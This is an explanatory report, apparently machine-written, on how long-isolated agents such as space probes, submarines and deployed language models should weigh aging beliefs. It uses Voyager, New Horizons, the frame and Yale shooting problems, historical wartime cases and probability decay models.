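# How Long-Isolated Autonomous Agents Should Act on Old Information

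## What it means for an agent to be cut off from updates

Autonomous machines and people under orders often have to act on information that is days, months or years old. A space probe may run for most of a year on commands its controllers wrote before contact stopped. A language model answers today's questions from text its developers gathered some time ago. Meanwhile the world keeps changing, and the agent has to choose what to do without seeing the changes. Spacecraft engineers, navies, statisticians and computer scientists have all developed methods for handling this, but the methods do not agree.

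An *agent* here is a system, or a person under orders, that chooses actions based on beliefs about the world. Having beliefs in this sense doesn't require a mind. A number in a flight computer's memory is a belief if the craft's behaviour depends on it, and so is whatever in a language model's weights leads it to give a certain name when asked who is prime minister. The *operators* are the people the agent answers to and who normally send it instructions and news, such as a mission team, a naval headquarters ashore, or the company that runs a model. *Isolation* is a period in which the agent receives no updates, or receives them too late to guide its next action.

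This report's running example is a hypothetical uncrewed underwater vehicle on a long survey. Thirty days ago its operators told it that a harbour was open, and it has received nothing since. It now has to decide whether to go there. It can surface and call for news first, but that takes time and battery charge, and it may get no answer.

### Old beliefs and false ones

*Belief age* is the time since anyone last checked the evidence for a belief against the world, not the time since the agent received the message. Suppose the operators told the vehicle about the harbour 30 days ago, relying on a harbour master's notice that was already a week old. The vehicle's belief is then 37 days old, but the vehicle cannot know this unless the message included the date of the notice.

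A *stale belief* is one whose subject may have changed since the agent last checked it. It may still be true. Harbours tend to stay open for long stretches, so a month-old report that one is open is probably right more often than not. A recent report can also be wrong, because the harbour could have closed an hour after the message was sent or the harbour master could have made a mistake. An agent that discarded every belief past a certain age would lose a lot of good information, and after a long enough silence it would have nothing left to act on.

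How much a belief's age should count depends on the *change rate*, written λ, which is the chance per unit of time that the fact behind the belief stops being true. Suppose a deep commercial port has shut once in fifty years, while a small fishing harbour silts up most winters. A report that either one is open is equally reliable on the day it is sent, but thirty days later the report about the commercial port deserves much more trust. The vehicle's estimate of λ is also a belief from before it lost contact.

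### Delay: Voyager 1 at one light-day

An agent can be isolated even when its radio link works perfectly. On 18 November 2026, Voyager 1, a NASA probe launched in 1977, reached a distance of one light-day from Earth, about 25.9 billion kilometres. A radio signal takes 24 hours to travel that far, so a question and its answer take two days. "It takes two days to diagnose anything with a spacecraft", the project manager, Suzanne Dodd, says in *Light-day journey* (Foust, 2026).

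A temperature that Voyager 1 records on Monday reaches the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California on Tuesday. If the engineers reply at once, their command reaches the probe on Wednesday, two days after the measurement, and they learn on Thursday whether it worked. Although all the messages get through, the engineers can't respond in time to a problem that develops in a few hours, so the probe has to handle it with rules already on board.

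NASA's Deep Space Network detected no signal from Voyager 1 at two scheduled sessions on 18 and 19 October. All contact with the probe runs through the network's large antennas, which are at three sites around the world. The signal returned on 20 October, before the team had sent any troubleshooting commands. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026), one group of thrusters had gone offline and its backups had turned on, a swap the onboard computers make automatically when they detect a problem. The cause of the signal loss was still under investigation at the end of the month.

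A different fault followed within weeks. On 14 November the Canberra antenna received the probe's carrier, the radio wave that normally carries its readings, with no data on it. The team made the problem public four days later in NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026). NASA was still working on a diagnosis on 27 November, according to Tangermann's *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (2026). In early December a NASA spokesperson, Abbey Interrante, told the *Boston Globe* that finding the cause "may take weeks or longer", a statement also quoted in Tangermann's *Scientists Holding Their Breath* (2026). A long repair seems likely, because Voyager 1 also sent an empty carrier in November 2023, apparently because of a fault in the flight data subsystem, the onboard computer that packages readings for transmission, and normal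 science operations did not resume until June 2024.

In this outage, the people on Earth are the ones with outdated information, though only some of what they know is out of date. The engineers' last readings from inside the spacecraft date from before the data stopped, and they get older each day. Other knowledge stays current because the carrier wave shows that some systems still work. Jspace News' *Voyager 1 passed one light-day amid a data outage* (2026) explains that if the wave reaches Earth at all, the probe's antenna and transmitter must be working, and the computer that controls its orientation must still be keeping it aimed at the planet.

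The probe's position is the clearest case of an old belief that held. NASA's *Mission Status* page gave the time of the crossing in advance to the second, 2:16:07 a.m. Pacific time, at a distance of 16,094,799,096 miles. Voyager 1 coasts at about 61,000 kilometres an hour and, according to Jspace News, cannot speed up or slow down, so no fault on board could change the date. According to the laboratory's own account, reprinted in YubaNet's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Makes History Reaching One Light-Day from Earth* (2026), engineers confirmed the crossing from the carrier signal and trajectory calculations. The carrier signal gave them some fresh evidence, but they relied mostly on a belief whose λ is close to zero. Even without data from the spacecraft, they can predict where it will be next month, though they cannot tell how warm its propellant is today.

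### Planned silence: New Horizons and the submarine

Operators sometimes choose to cut an agent off from updates. New Horizons, the NASA probe that flew past Pluto in 2015, spends long cruise periods in hibernation to save money and reduce wear. The craft spins in a stable attitude with much of its equipment unpowered while the flight computer monitors its condition. Its longest hibernation began on 7 August 2025, on commands that controllers had sent on 23 July, and lasted 321 days, compared with the previous record of 273. On 23 June 2026, controllers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland confirmed that it had woken on commands stored aboard since July 2025. The confirmation signal took 8 hours and 52 minutes to arrive.

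In the meantime, the craft broadcast a simple status tone once a week. NASA (2026) reported when the craft woke that every tone had been "green", meaning that all was well on board. Three instruments kept measuring charged particles and dust around the clock and stored the results, but operators sent no commands and retrieved no data. The operators in Maryland therefore had information about the spacecraft's health that was never much more than a week old, while the spacecraft's information about what they wanted dated from the previous summer. An agent can be almost entirely cut off from news of its operators while they still receive regular news of it.

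Some of those wishes depended on matters that were still undecided. When the hibernation began, NASA (2025) said that New Horizons "may" wake in late June 2026, pending a final budget for the 2026 fiscal year, but the commands to wake were already aboard. If the funding had fallen through and nobody had sent a new command, the spacecraft would have woken on schedule for a mission that no longer had funds. The old plan turned out to still be right, but the spacecraft had no way to check this.

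The crew of a missile submarine on patrol listen for broadcasts from shore but ordinarily do not transmit, because a transmission could give away the boat's position. Seawater blocks most radio, so listening limits how deep the boat can go and requires it to trail receiving equipment. Headquarters can send news but can't be sure the crew will receive it. The crew cannot acknowledge the news, ask what it means, or report that their own situation has changed. The people who write the crew's orders know that the crew will not be able to discuss them once at sea.

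Planning a period of silence makes the silence easier to interpret. When both sides know that no message is due before June, a quiet radio in March is no evidence that anything has gone wrong. The missed contacts with Voyager 1 in October, however, suggested a problem because the antennas were listening on a schedule. An agent therefore needs to know what it was supposed to hear, and when, before it can draw any conclusion from hearing nothing. Planning also gives operators time to prepare. For example, the New Horizons team loaded new fault-protection software before the hibernation to suit a craft farther from the Sun than its designers had intended.

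### Frozen knowledge: the deployed language model

A language model can be out of date even in the middle of a conversation. Its developers train it on a large body of text that contains little or nothing written after a certain date, the *training cutoff*. People then use the model, often for many months. It receives their messages within seconds, but it interprets them using background knowledge that stops around the cutoff.

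A programmer might ask a model to write code that uses a popular software library. The model's knowledge of the library dates from before the cutoff, so if the maintainers have since renamed a function that the code calls, the code will fail. Nothing in the request points to the problem, because the programmer had no reason to mention it. Many deployed models can search the web or consult the latest documentation, and what they find is as current as its source. But a model that assumes its knowledge of the library is up to date has no obvious reason to check.

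A model is like a space probe up to a point. Both run on information loaded beforehand, and their operators have more recent information. Some of what was loaded stays accurate for decades, like Voyager 1's trajectory or a model's knowledge of arithmetic, while some goes out of date within weeks, like a temperature reading or a model's knowledge of who holds a given office.

One difference between a spacecraft and a language model is that the spacecraft carries a clock, so it can act on a stored command at a set time eleven months later. A language model has no built-in sense of the date. The software around it can insert the date into its instructions or let it read a computer's clock, but otherwise the model has to guess. Without the present date, it cannot work out how old its information is, even if it has its exact training cutoff. The cutoff is harder to measure than it sounds, and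 it is only an upper limit on how recent the information is, because much of the training text describes the world as it was years earlier.

Voyager 1 and a general-purpose model also differ in their tasks. Voyager 1 has to stay pointed at Earth, keep its propellant from freezing, take measurements and send them home. Engineers could list the facts these tasks depend on and consider what should happen if each one changed. A general-purpose model may be asked about tax law, then a drug interaction, then last night's football. Nobody can list all the beliefs it will rely on, let alone estimate how often each one changes. A model confined to a narrow job, with the date in its instructions and a current database to consult, is much more like the probe.

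A probe can detect that no command has arrived for a given number of days, and its designers can write a rule for that event. A language model with frozen knowledge gets no such signal, because people keep writing to it and it keeps replying as usual, however many months of information it is missing.

### Three questions and four views

All these agents must decide how much to discount a belief of a given age, when to act on what they know and when to wait for contact or seek it, and how to show people or other machines how old their information is. For example, if the underwater vehicle tells another vessel that "the harbour is open" without adding that this comes from a month-old message, the other vessel will take it for a current observation.

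There are four competing views on these questions. They draw on deep-space operations, submarine service, distributed computing (the study of networked machines that must work together over unreliable links) and estimation theory (the mathematics of inferring a system's state from imperfect measurements).

- **Carry on until told otherwise.** Orders and beliefs stand until news revokes them, so the vehicle heads for the harbour as if the message had come this morning.
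- **Trust each belief less as it ages.** Confidence should fall with time at a pace that suits the fact in question, so the vehicle works out how likely the harbour is to be open still and weighs that chance against its other options.
- **Fall back to a safe state and seek contact.** Past a set length of silence the vehicle stops pursuing its task, enters a *fallback state* (a limited, low-risk mode) and tries to reach its operators, much as a spacecraft does when its *command loss timer*, a countdown that each received command resets, runs out.
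- **Act on delegated judgement.** Operators who expect a silence should say beforehand what they want to achieve and how much the agent may decide alone, so the vehicle asks what they sent it out to do and picks whichever harbour, or none, best serves that purpose.

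## First view: carry on until told otherwise

On the first view, the agent should keep heading for the harbour as if thirty days of silence made no difference. There are good reasons for this view, though it sounds careless, and two of the longest-running machines in space depend on something close to it.

Most of the facts an agent relies on stay true for longer than most silences last. The commercial port has shut once in fifty years, so the chance that it closed during a month of silence is only about 1 in 600. A vehicle that surfaced to check would nearly always use time and battery charge to confirm what it already believed.

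An agent also can't re-examine all its beliefs at once, because it needs some of them to check the others. Besides its belief about the harbour, the vehicle relies on a chart of the seabed, the strength of its hull and the radio frequency its operators use. If it stopped trusting the frequency, it couldn't ask them about the harbour.

An agent that sticks to its plan also helps its operators, because they can work out roughly where it is and what it is doing without hearing from it. An agent that kept revising its beliefs on its own might choose better at each step, but its operators would have to guess what it had decided, and a rescue ship might search the wrong stretch of sea.

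### The frame problem

Re-examining everything is a long-standing difficulty in artificial intelligence. In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe actions in formal logic, so that a program could work out what would be true after a series of them. They ran into what is called the *frame problem*: they had to state what each action changes and also what it leaves unchanged, and the second list is enormous.

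The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* uses a red object in a house to illustrate the problem. One rule gives an object a new colour after someone paints it, and another gives it a new position after someone moves it. Someone paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden. A person would conclude that the object in the garden is blue, but the two rules alone imply only that it is in the garden, because they don't exclude the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

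A programmer can add a rule that moving an object doesn't change its colour, and another that painting it doesn't change its position. But most actions don't change most properties, so the programmer needs a rule for almost every pair of action and property. A hundred actions and a thousand properties would require almost 100,000 rules, nearly all of them too obvious for anyone to want to write down.

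The usual remedy is the *common sense law of inertia*, a default assumption that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. For example, we assume that moving an object doesn't change its color, but we have to withdraw that conclusion if we learn that the mover dropped it into a pot of paint. Classical logic can't express this default, because a new premise never removes an old conclusion. Researchers therefore developed *nonmonotonic* logics, in which new information can cancel a conclusion.

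Working programs often use a version that takes less computation, which the computer scientist Drew McDermott named the "sleeping dog" strategy. The program updates the beliefs that an action obviously affects and leaves the rest alone. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard records the cup's new position and doesn't reconsider the temperature of the room. If a spoon was in the cup, the robot will now be wrong about where the spoon is. Occasional errors like this are acceptable because checking every belief in a very large store after every movement would take far too much computation.

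The philosopher Jerry Fodor questioned whether most facts stay the same. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching off the fridge changes a fact about every particle in the universe. This deliberately silly example shows that whether most facts persist depends on which facts one counts. Engineers avoid this problem by choosing the few facts that matter to a task and asking how stable those are, which works when they know the task in advance.

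The default is harder to justify for an isolated agent than in a logic problem. The robot knows that it moved the cup, but the underwater vehicle may not know that a storm has blocked the harbour entrance. To keep believing that the harbour is open, it has to assume that its operators would have learned of a closure and sent a message, and that the message would have arrived. If it has spent the month too deep to receive anything, the absence of a message is no evidence that the harbour is open.

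### The Yale shooting problem

Even when an agent knows about every event, the default can go wrong. The standard demonstration, now called the Yale shooting problem, comes from Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, which they revised for a journal as *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987). Someone loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots a person with it. Four axioms describe the situation:

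1. The person is alive at the start.
2. After anyone loads the gun, it is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded when someone fires it at the person, the person dies. This counts as an exception to the tendency of living people to stay alive.
4. Any fact that is true before an event is still true after it, unless that fact is an exception for that event.

The logic then allows as few exceptions as possible. There has to be at least one, because if nothing else interferes, the gun stays loaded and the shot kills the person, which is an exception under the third axiom.

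Working forward in time gives the expected result. Nothing in the axioms implies that loading the gun harms the person or that waiting unloads it, so the person is still alive and the gun still loaded when it is fired, and the shot is fatal.

Working backward from the shot gives a different story. If we assume, as the default allows, that the person stays alive through the shot, then by the third axiom the gun can't have been loaded when it was fired. But it was loaded when the wait began, so it must have become unloaded during the wait. That is also an exception, but it is the only one in this story.

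| Moment | Expected story | Rival story |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Person alive | Person alive |
| After loading | Person alive, gun loaded | Person alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | Person alive, gun loaded | Person alive, gun not loaded |
| After the shot | Person dead | Person alive |
| The one exception | The shot ends a life | Waiting unloads the gun |

Both stories satisfy all four axioms, and neither contains an unnecessary exception. The same two stories appeared in all three logics that Hanks and McDermott tested. A program that may conclude only what is true in every such story can conclude only that the person is either alive or dead, which is useless. Raymond Reiter, who devised one of the logics, thought of default reasoning as picking one story and reasoning within it until new information forces a change. A program built that way could pick the rival story and conclude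 that the person is alive.

They discussed Yoav Shoham's repair, which is to make the assumptions in chronological order. The program first assumes that the gun stays loaded during the wait, which rules out the person surviving the shot. Later work produced other adequate solutions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical frame problem as more or less solved.

But Hanks and McDermott noticed a limit to the repair that matters more for isolated agents than the original puzzle does. They remarked that if several years passed between the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded. Under the repaired rule, the gun stays loaded forever because the axioms don't include the length of the wait. Similarly, the vehicle would reach the same conclusion about the harbour after thirty years as after thirty days. The second view takes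 elapsed time into account.

Old beliefs can also conflict in ways that the order of events does not settle. Suppose the vehicle believes the harbour is open, and its operators told it that the harbour authority keeps a light burning at the entrance whenever it is. The vehicle arrives and sees no light. Either the harbour has closed or the authority has changed its practice, and the rule "keep your old beliefs" does not determine which belief the vehicle should give up.

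### Voyager's stored directions to Earth

This view has worked best aboard the two Voyager probes. When their interstellar mission began in 1990, JPL's engineers had fewer than 1,700 words (small units of storage) of computer memory on each craft for its instructions and antenna directions. Thirty years of separate orders would not fit, so they loaded a *baseline sequence*, a programme of routine observations that repeats indefinitely. *Voyager Approach to Maintaining Science Data Acquisition for a 30 Year Extended Mission*, a project plan last updated in 1997, says the sequence includes continuous readings from the instruments, a weekly recording of plasma waves, and a roll every three months to calibrate the magnetometer. The cycle restarts itself once a year. Engineers can add to it from Earth, but if they lost the ability to send commands, most of the observations would continue and a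 backup set of instructions would cut back the rest.

For any of this to be useful, the antenna had to stay pointed at Earth. The engineers therefore also stored a table of pointing commands, which ran until 7 December 2020 on Voyager 1 and 23 July 2017 on Voyager 2. They tested the pointing accuracy every six months. By the time of the 1997 plan, they had never needed to correct the table and expected they never would.

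That record covers only about seven years of a thirty-year forecast, but what followed is encouraging. Matsumoto (2016), a JPL flight software engineer, explains in *Voyager Interstellar Mission* that in 2009 the team extended both tables to 2030 because memory had become free and the mission looked likely to last longer, not because of pointing errors. An operations schedule for June 2025 (NASA, 2025) still lists "BASELINE" as the command load on both spacecraft.

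The table still works when it is old because Earth's direction depends on Earth's orbit and the probe's path, and engineers can calculate both decades ahead. They stored a forecast of how the direction would change, so the probe doesn't have to treat the last known direction as current. In 1990 Voyager 1 was about forty times as far from the Sun as Earth is, and from there Earth appeared to swing nearly 3 degrees from side to side each year. An antenna fixed on Earth's position in one month would have been well off target six months later.

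Other stored predictions became less accurate over time. The engineers had timed the baseline's main events for when large antennas on Earth could receive them, and had allowed for the stars rising about four minutes earlier each day. Small errors still accumulated, and according to Matsumoto the team had to shift the schedule in 2006 on Voyager 1 and in 2009 on Voyager 2.

The forecast of electrical power was much less accurate. Under the 1997 plan, a table of dated events aboard each craft would end the use of its gyroscopes in January 2004 on Voyager 2 and January 2007 on Voyager 1. Voyager 2 actually used its gyroscopes routinely until March 2016, and Matsumoto expected Voyager 1 to have enough power for them until early 2017. Part of the difference probably comes from other equipment that the team switched off in the meantime. Even so, if Voyager 2 had stopped receiving commands in 1997,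 it would have stopped using its gyroscopes in 2004 based on a forecast that nobody could correct. The same computer held both predictions, but only the one about Earth's direction was reliable enough to use for decades without correction.

Predictable behaviour has also helped the operators. Software on the ground compares readings from the onboard command computer with a simulation of what the computer should be doing, and alerts the team when the two differ. This comparison would be much harder if the craft improvised.

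In 2023, Voyager 2's stored schedule gave its team a fallback after a mistake. On 21 July, commands from Earth accidentally turned the craft's antenna 2 degrees away from the planet, which cut off communication in both directions. JPL's *NASA Mission Update* (2023) explained that the craft is programmed to reset its orientation several times a year, and that the next reset was due on 15 October. The team therefore knew when the older instructions should correct the error and restore contact. Before then, the Canberra antenna sent a very powerful signal telling the craft to turn back, and data resumed on 4 August, so nobody found out whether the October reset would have worked by itself.

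### New Orleans: the war was still on

The Battle of New Orleans is a popular example of people dying because of old news. British and American negotiators signed the Treaty of Ghent on 24 December 1814, and the armies fought on 8 January 1815, before word of the treaty could cross the Atlantic. The introduction to the treaty in the National Archives' *Milestone Documents* places the battle "after the official peace".

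The battle began more than five weeks before the war ended, whichever of the reported dates is used. Under the treaty's first article, in the transcript headed *The Treaty of Ghent*, hostilities were to end "as soon as this Treaty shall have been ratified by both parties". According to Christopher Klein on History.com, Britain ratified the treaty within days, but it did not reach Washington until 14 February, and the Senate approved it on the 16th. The National Park Service's *The Treaty of Ghent* puts American ratification on 15 February and the official end of the war on the 18th.

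Faster news of the signing might not have stopped the attack either. In October 1814 Earl Bathurst, the British war secretary, had written secretly to Sir Edward Pakenham, the general who would lead it. The War of 1812 Magazine's *Instructions to Major-General Sir Edward Pakenham for the New Orleans Campaign* (2011) reproduces the letter. Bathurst warned Pakenham that he might hear of a signed peace during the campaign, and told him to keep fighting until he had "official information that The President has actually ratified the Treaty". Bathurst was ordering Pakenham to follow the first view, and he defined exactly what would count as being told otherwise. This was sensible, because the president might refuse to ratify the treaty and leave a British army exposed.

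So Pakenham's belief that the two countries were at war was old but still true. However, the value of winning had changed without his knowledge. The treaty required each side to return captured territory, and the National Park Service thinks a British victory would probably not have reopened the terms. Pakenham sent about 5,400 men against a strong defensive line and died in the assault. Bathurst had also told him in his letter not to risk serious losses for a small advantage, and knowing the terms might have changed how large he thought the advantage was. An agent may therefore be right about the condition named in its orders but not know about another change that should determine what it does next.

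The negotiators planned for slow news at sea. Under the second article, in the text published by GovInfo, the rule on returning captured ships took effect off most of the North American coast twelve days after ratification.

### The Shenandoah: mixed news and no one to revoke the orders

The Confederate raider CSS Shenandoah is a better example of a crew following orders that no longer served a purpose. Robert E. Lee surrendered the Confederacy's main army in April 1865. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A Confederate Raider Fired the Final Shots of the Civil War*, the ship's crew sank 24 American merchant vessels that June, "unaware that the conflict had already ended".

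The crew knew more than that suggests. On 22 June they captured two whalers in the Bering Sea, and one of the captains told the officers that President Lincoln had been assassinated in April (Hughes, 2015, *The Final Gun*). The next day they took the Susan Abigail and found newspapers aboard reporting that the Confederate capital had fallen and Lee had surrendered. According to Klein, the Shenandoah's commander, James Waddell, gave more weight to another article, in which the Confederate president, Jefferson Davis, called on the South to fight on. Five days later the crew seized ten whalers in a single day.

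Waddell stopped only after 2 August, when the Shenandoah met the Barracouta, a British merchant ship from San Francisco. Its two-week-old newspapers left no doubt that the war was over. One of his officers, Lieutenant William Whittle, called it "the darkest day of my life" in a journal entry quoted in Emerging Civil War's *Ending The War* (2020). Waddell then sailed for Liverpool and surrendered to the British government in November.

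The case is weak evidence against the default itself. Under the default, a belief stands unless there is evidence to the contrary, and by 23 June Waddell had some. He went wrong in how he treated that evidence. He had reasons to doubt that the war was over, since the newspapers came from an enemy ship and Lee's surrender did not by itself end the war. But he was also burning ships, which nobody could restore, based on a belief about a losing side in the last months of a war, and beliefs of that kind go out of date quickly.

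Pakenham's orders specified what message would end his task and who would send it. Waddell was waiting for word from a government that no longer existed, so no official order to stop could have reached him. He eventually accepted a neutral ship's newspapers instead.

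## Second view: trust each belief less as it ages

On the second view, the vehicle keeps the old belief but attaches a probability to it, and lowers that probability as the silence continues, faster for facts that change often. It is hard to decide how fast the probability should fall and where it should stop.

### The basic decay rule

Suppose the harbour has a 1 per cent chance of closing on any given day, whatever the season and however long it has been open. The chance that it stays open through one day is 0.99, through two days 0.99 × 0.99, and through thirty days 0.99 multiplied by itself thirty times, or about 0.74. Closures don't wait for midnight, so we can cut the time more finely. If we divide a period τ into n equal steps, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − λτ/n)^n. As n grows, this approaches

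e^(−λτ)

where λ is the change rate and τ is the belief age. With λ = 0.01 per day and τ = 30 days, the result is again 0.74. The vehicle's belief is really a week older than the message, and at 37 days the figure is 0.69. For the commercial port, λ is about 0.00005 per day and the thirty-day figure is 0.998.

A belief's half-life, the time it takes to lose half its probability, is 0.69/λ. For the belief about the harbour, that is 69 days. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) applies the idea to language models. It defines a fact's "temporal staleness" as the probability that the fact is outdated when someone asks about it, given that it was true at the training cutoff. Under the decay rule this is 1 − e^(−λτ). According to the paper, validity in rapidly changing fields falls below 50 per cent within six months of the cutoff, which means a half-life of six months or less.

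The rule holds only if a fact's chance of changing doesn't depend on how long it has been true, so that a harbour open for ten years is as likely to close tomorrow as one that opened yesterday. By contrast, someone in an office with a fixed term is very likely to stay through the first year and to leave on a known date, so an expiry date describes the belief better than a decay rate does. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language-model agents notice when their memories have lapsed, uses such dates. One of its prompts instructs a model to estimate the latest plausible date on which a user's situation still holds. A condition "for 6 weeks" gets an exact end date, while a move to a new city gets a date far in the future.

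### Decay towards the base rate

The basic rule gives the chance that the harbour has stayed open without a break, which falls below one in a thousand after two years. But the vehicle needs the chance that the harbour is open now, which is higher because closed harbours can reopen. A two-year-old report that the harbour was open therefore does not make it almost certain that the harbour is now closed.

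Let a be the rate at which an open harbour closes and b the rate at which a closed one reopens. If P is the probability that the harbour is open, then P falls at a rate of aP because of closures and rises at a rate of b(1 − P) because of reopenings. Starting from P = 1 at the time of the report, the solution is

P(open) = b/(a+b) + (a/(a+b)) e^(−(a+b)τ)

The first term is the *base rate*, the share of time the harbour is open in the long run. The second is what the old report adds, and only this part decays. With a = 0.01 and b = 0.02 per day, closures last 50 days on average and the harbour is open two thirds of the time. Thirty days after the report, P is 0.80. It then falls towards 0.67, the probability an agent should assign if it knows the base rate but has never had a report.

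The same reasoning applies to bad news. If the last report described the harbour as closed, the chance that it has since opened starts at zero, reaches 0.40 after thirty days and passes one half after about 46. A vehicle that has heard nothing for seven weeks should bet that the harbour is open, even though the only message it ever received described it as closed.

*On the Role of Age and Semantics of Information in Remote Estimation* (Luo and Pappas, 2025) works through a similar case. Its source switches between two states at random and spends 60 per cent of its time in state 0. A receiver that last observed state 1 should keep guessing 1 for three time steps and then switch to 0. The paper contrasts this with a "zero-order hold", the engineering equivalent of the first view, which keeps the last received value as the estimate until another arrives. It also gives conditions under which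 the two methods perform equally well. A report that our harbour is open is an example, because "open" always remains the likelier state and the views differ only in how confident the vehicle should be.

An agent doesn't need a long history to do this. The next state of a source of this sort depends only on its present state. Zanni, Assaad and Soleymani (2026) prove in *Age of Incorrect Information for Pull-Based State Estimation of General Markov Sources* that for these sources, the last observed state and the time since that observation determine the whole belief.

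Reliability need not fall smoothly to the base rate. In a second example from Luo and Pappas, a system in state 0 stays there at the next step only 20 per cent of the time, and a system in state 1 stays there only 30 per cent of the time. An observation of state 0 is therefore right with probability 0.20 after one step but 0.60 after two. A harbour that dries out at low tide is similar. A report made at high water that ships can enter is badly misleading six hours later, but useful again after twelve.

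### When the rate is itself a guess

So far the vehicle has known λ exactly. In practice its operators might have estimated it from a handful of closures. They can express their uncertainty as a probability distribution over possible rates and then average e^(−λτ) over it. A convenient choice is the gamma distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. We can think of them roughly as the evidence from seeing α closures in β days of watching. The average then has a simple form:

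(β/(β+τ))^α

With α = 1 and β = 100 days, the expected rate is still 0.01 per day, but the thirty-day figure is 0.77 instead of 0.74. It is higher because the true rate might be very low, and a harbour with a very low rate would almost certainly still be open. The difference grows with age:

| Belief age | Known closing rate, no reopening | Known closing and reopening rates | Uncertain closing rate, no reopening |
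|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 100 days | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 365 days | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.22 |

The choice of model makes little difference after a month, but after a year it matters more than anything else. An agent that expects a long isolation should therefore give more attention to whether a fact that stops being true can become true again than to estimating λ to the second decimal place.

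An uncertain rate also lets the agent learn. If the operators had watched the harbour for another 200 days without seeing it close, β would rise to 300 and the thirty-day figure to 0.91. With a fixed rate, those 200 days would make no difference. But the vehicle can't add to that record while out of touch, so the operators have to collect the evidence before it leaves.

### Quantities that drift

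Many beliefs are estimates of quantities, such as a temperature or a position, and these can become wrong by degrees. The usual tool for tracking a changing quantity from imperfect measurements is the Kalman filter. Its prediction step carries the estimate forward using a model of how the quantity changes, and increases the variance (the square of the typical error) to allow for changes that the model can't predict. When a measurement arrives, the update step combines it with the prediction and reduces the variance. An isolated agent gets no measurements from outside, so it can only repeat the prediction step.

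For a single quantity, one prediction turns the estimate x into fx and the variance p into f²p + q, where f describes how much of the present value carries over to the next step and q is the variance of the unpredictable change. If f = 1, each step adds q, so after n steps the variance is p + nq and the typical error grows roughly with the square root of the time. If f is between 0 and 1, the quantity tends to return to its average, as sea temperature returns to its seasonal norm. The variance then levels off at q/(1 − f²), the quantity's ordinary spread, just as the belief about the harbour settles at its base rate. *From Information Freshness to Semantics of Information and Goal-oriented Communications* (Luo, Delfani and colleagues, 2025), a survey, explains that for linear systems with bell-shaped noise, the estimation error rises steadily with the age of the information. For Voyager 1's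 trajectory q is close to zero, so a prediction made far in advance was still good.

The underwater vehicle's own position is a much worse case. Satellite navigation signals don't reach it underwater, so between position fixes it uses *dead reckoning*, which estimates its position from its last fix and its speed and heading since then. Suppose each hour adds an independent random error of typically 100 metres. Because independent errors partly cancel, the total error is typically about 490 metres after a day and 2.7 kilometres after thirty days.

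Steady errors accumulate on a straight course. A compass error of half a degree puts the vehicle off to one side by about 0.9 per cent of the distance it covers. At 1.5 metres per second it travels 130 kilometres a day, so the error grows by about 1.1 kilometres a day and reaches 34 kilometres after thirty days. If the vehicle surveys back and forth and ends where it began, almost all of this error cancels.

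If the filter's model includes only the random error, it will calculate an uncertainty of 2.7 kilometres when the vehicle is really 34 kilometres from its calculated position. Engineers who think of the compass error can prevent this by adding it to the filter as a second unknown, so that the calculated uncertainty grows in proportion to distance. The uncertainty from the prediction step is trustworthy only if the model includes the main sources of error.

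### Trucks at the loading dock

Soon after the Yale shooting problem appeared, computer scientists proposed that an agent's confidence that a fact persists should decay over time. Dean and Kanazawa (1988), in *Probabilistic Temporal Reasoning*, objected that an agent may otherwise have to believe a fact persists indefinitely because it can't identify an event that ended it. In a fuller version of the theory, *Persistence and Probabilistic Projection* (1989), they give the example of a commuter who leaves a newspaper on a train. The commuter can predict that the newspaper will be gone on the next ride, but not who will take it or when. An agent that keeps each belief until it learns of an event that made it false would expect to find the newspaper still on the seat.

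Their remedy was to replace the single default with a separate *survivor function* for each type of fact, which gives the probability that a fact of that type still holds after a given time. Their test case was a robot foreman that loads trucks at a factory, where drivers who wait too long may leave. If the chance that a truck is still at the dock falls by 5 per cent every fifteen minutes, it is 0.81 after an hour and 0.66 after two. If the robot is unsure when the truck arrived, it can multiply the probability of each possible arrival time by the chance that a truck arriving then would still be there, and add up the results.

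The system learned its rates by recording how long trucks stayed, counting only trucks that left without being loaded. Patient drivers are more likely to wait until the robot loads their trucks, so this sample probably contains too many impatient drivers. An isolated agent's records may have a similar bias if they cover only the changes that someone saw from beginning to end.

Dean and Kanazawa acknowledged weaknesses in exponential decay. The probability falls fastest at the start, whereas many real facts stay true for a while, then mostly stop being true around their average lifetime. Suppose two similar trucks arrive one after the other. Under exponential decay, the earlier truck soon has a low probability of still being there, so the robot gives priority to the later one, which is probably the wrong order. Dean and Kanazawa added a delay before the probability starts to fall, and suggested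 a straight-line decline as an alternative.

Weber (1989), in *Familiar Problems in Probabilistic Causal Reasoning*, pointed out another flaw. A survivor function can update a belief by itself only if the fact, once it ends, never becomes true again. The base-rate formula corrects this flaw. Robot mapping has the same problem when a mug leaves the kitchen table and comes back. The field's usual method is a *persistence filter*, which combines a survivor function with a camera's imperfect detections. *Perpetua* (2025) extends it to features that both disappear and reappear.

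### Three ages on one timeline

To reduce its trust in a belief as the belief ages, an agent needs a measure of age, and communications engineers have defined several. The *age of information* is the time since the source generated the newest update the receiver has. It corresponds to belief age if the source checked the fact when it wrote the message. The *age of incorrect information* is the time since the receiver's estimate last agreed with the world. *How Far Back in Time a Digital Twin Reflects the State* (Cosandal and Ulukus, 2026) adds the *age of staleness*, the time since the receiver's present estimate was last true.

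If X(t) is the state of the world at time t, X̂(t) is the estimate, and u(t) is when the source generated the latest received update, the definitions are:

- Age of information = t − u(t)
- Age of incorrect information = t − (latest t′ at which X(t′) = X̂(t′))
- Age of staleness = t − (latest t′ at which X(t′) = X̂(t))

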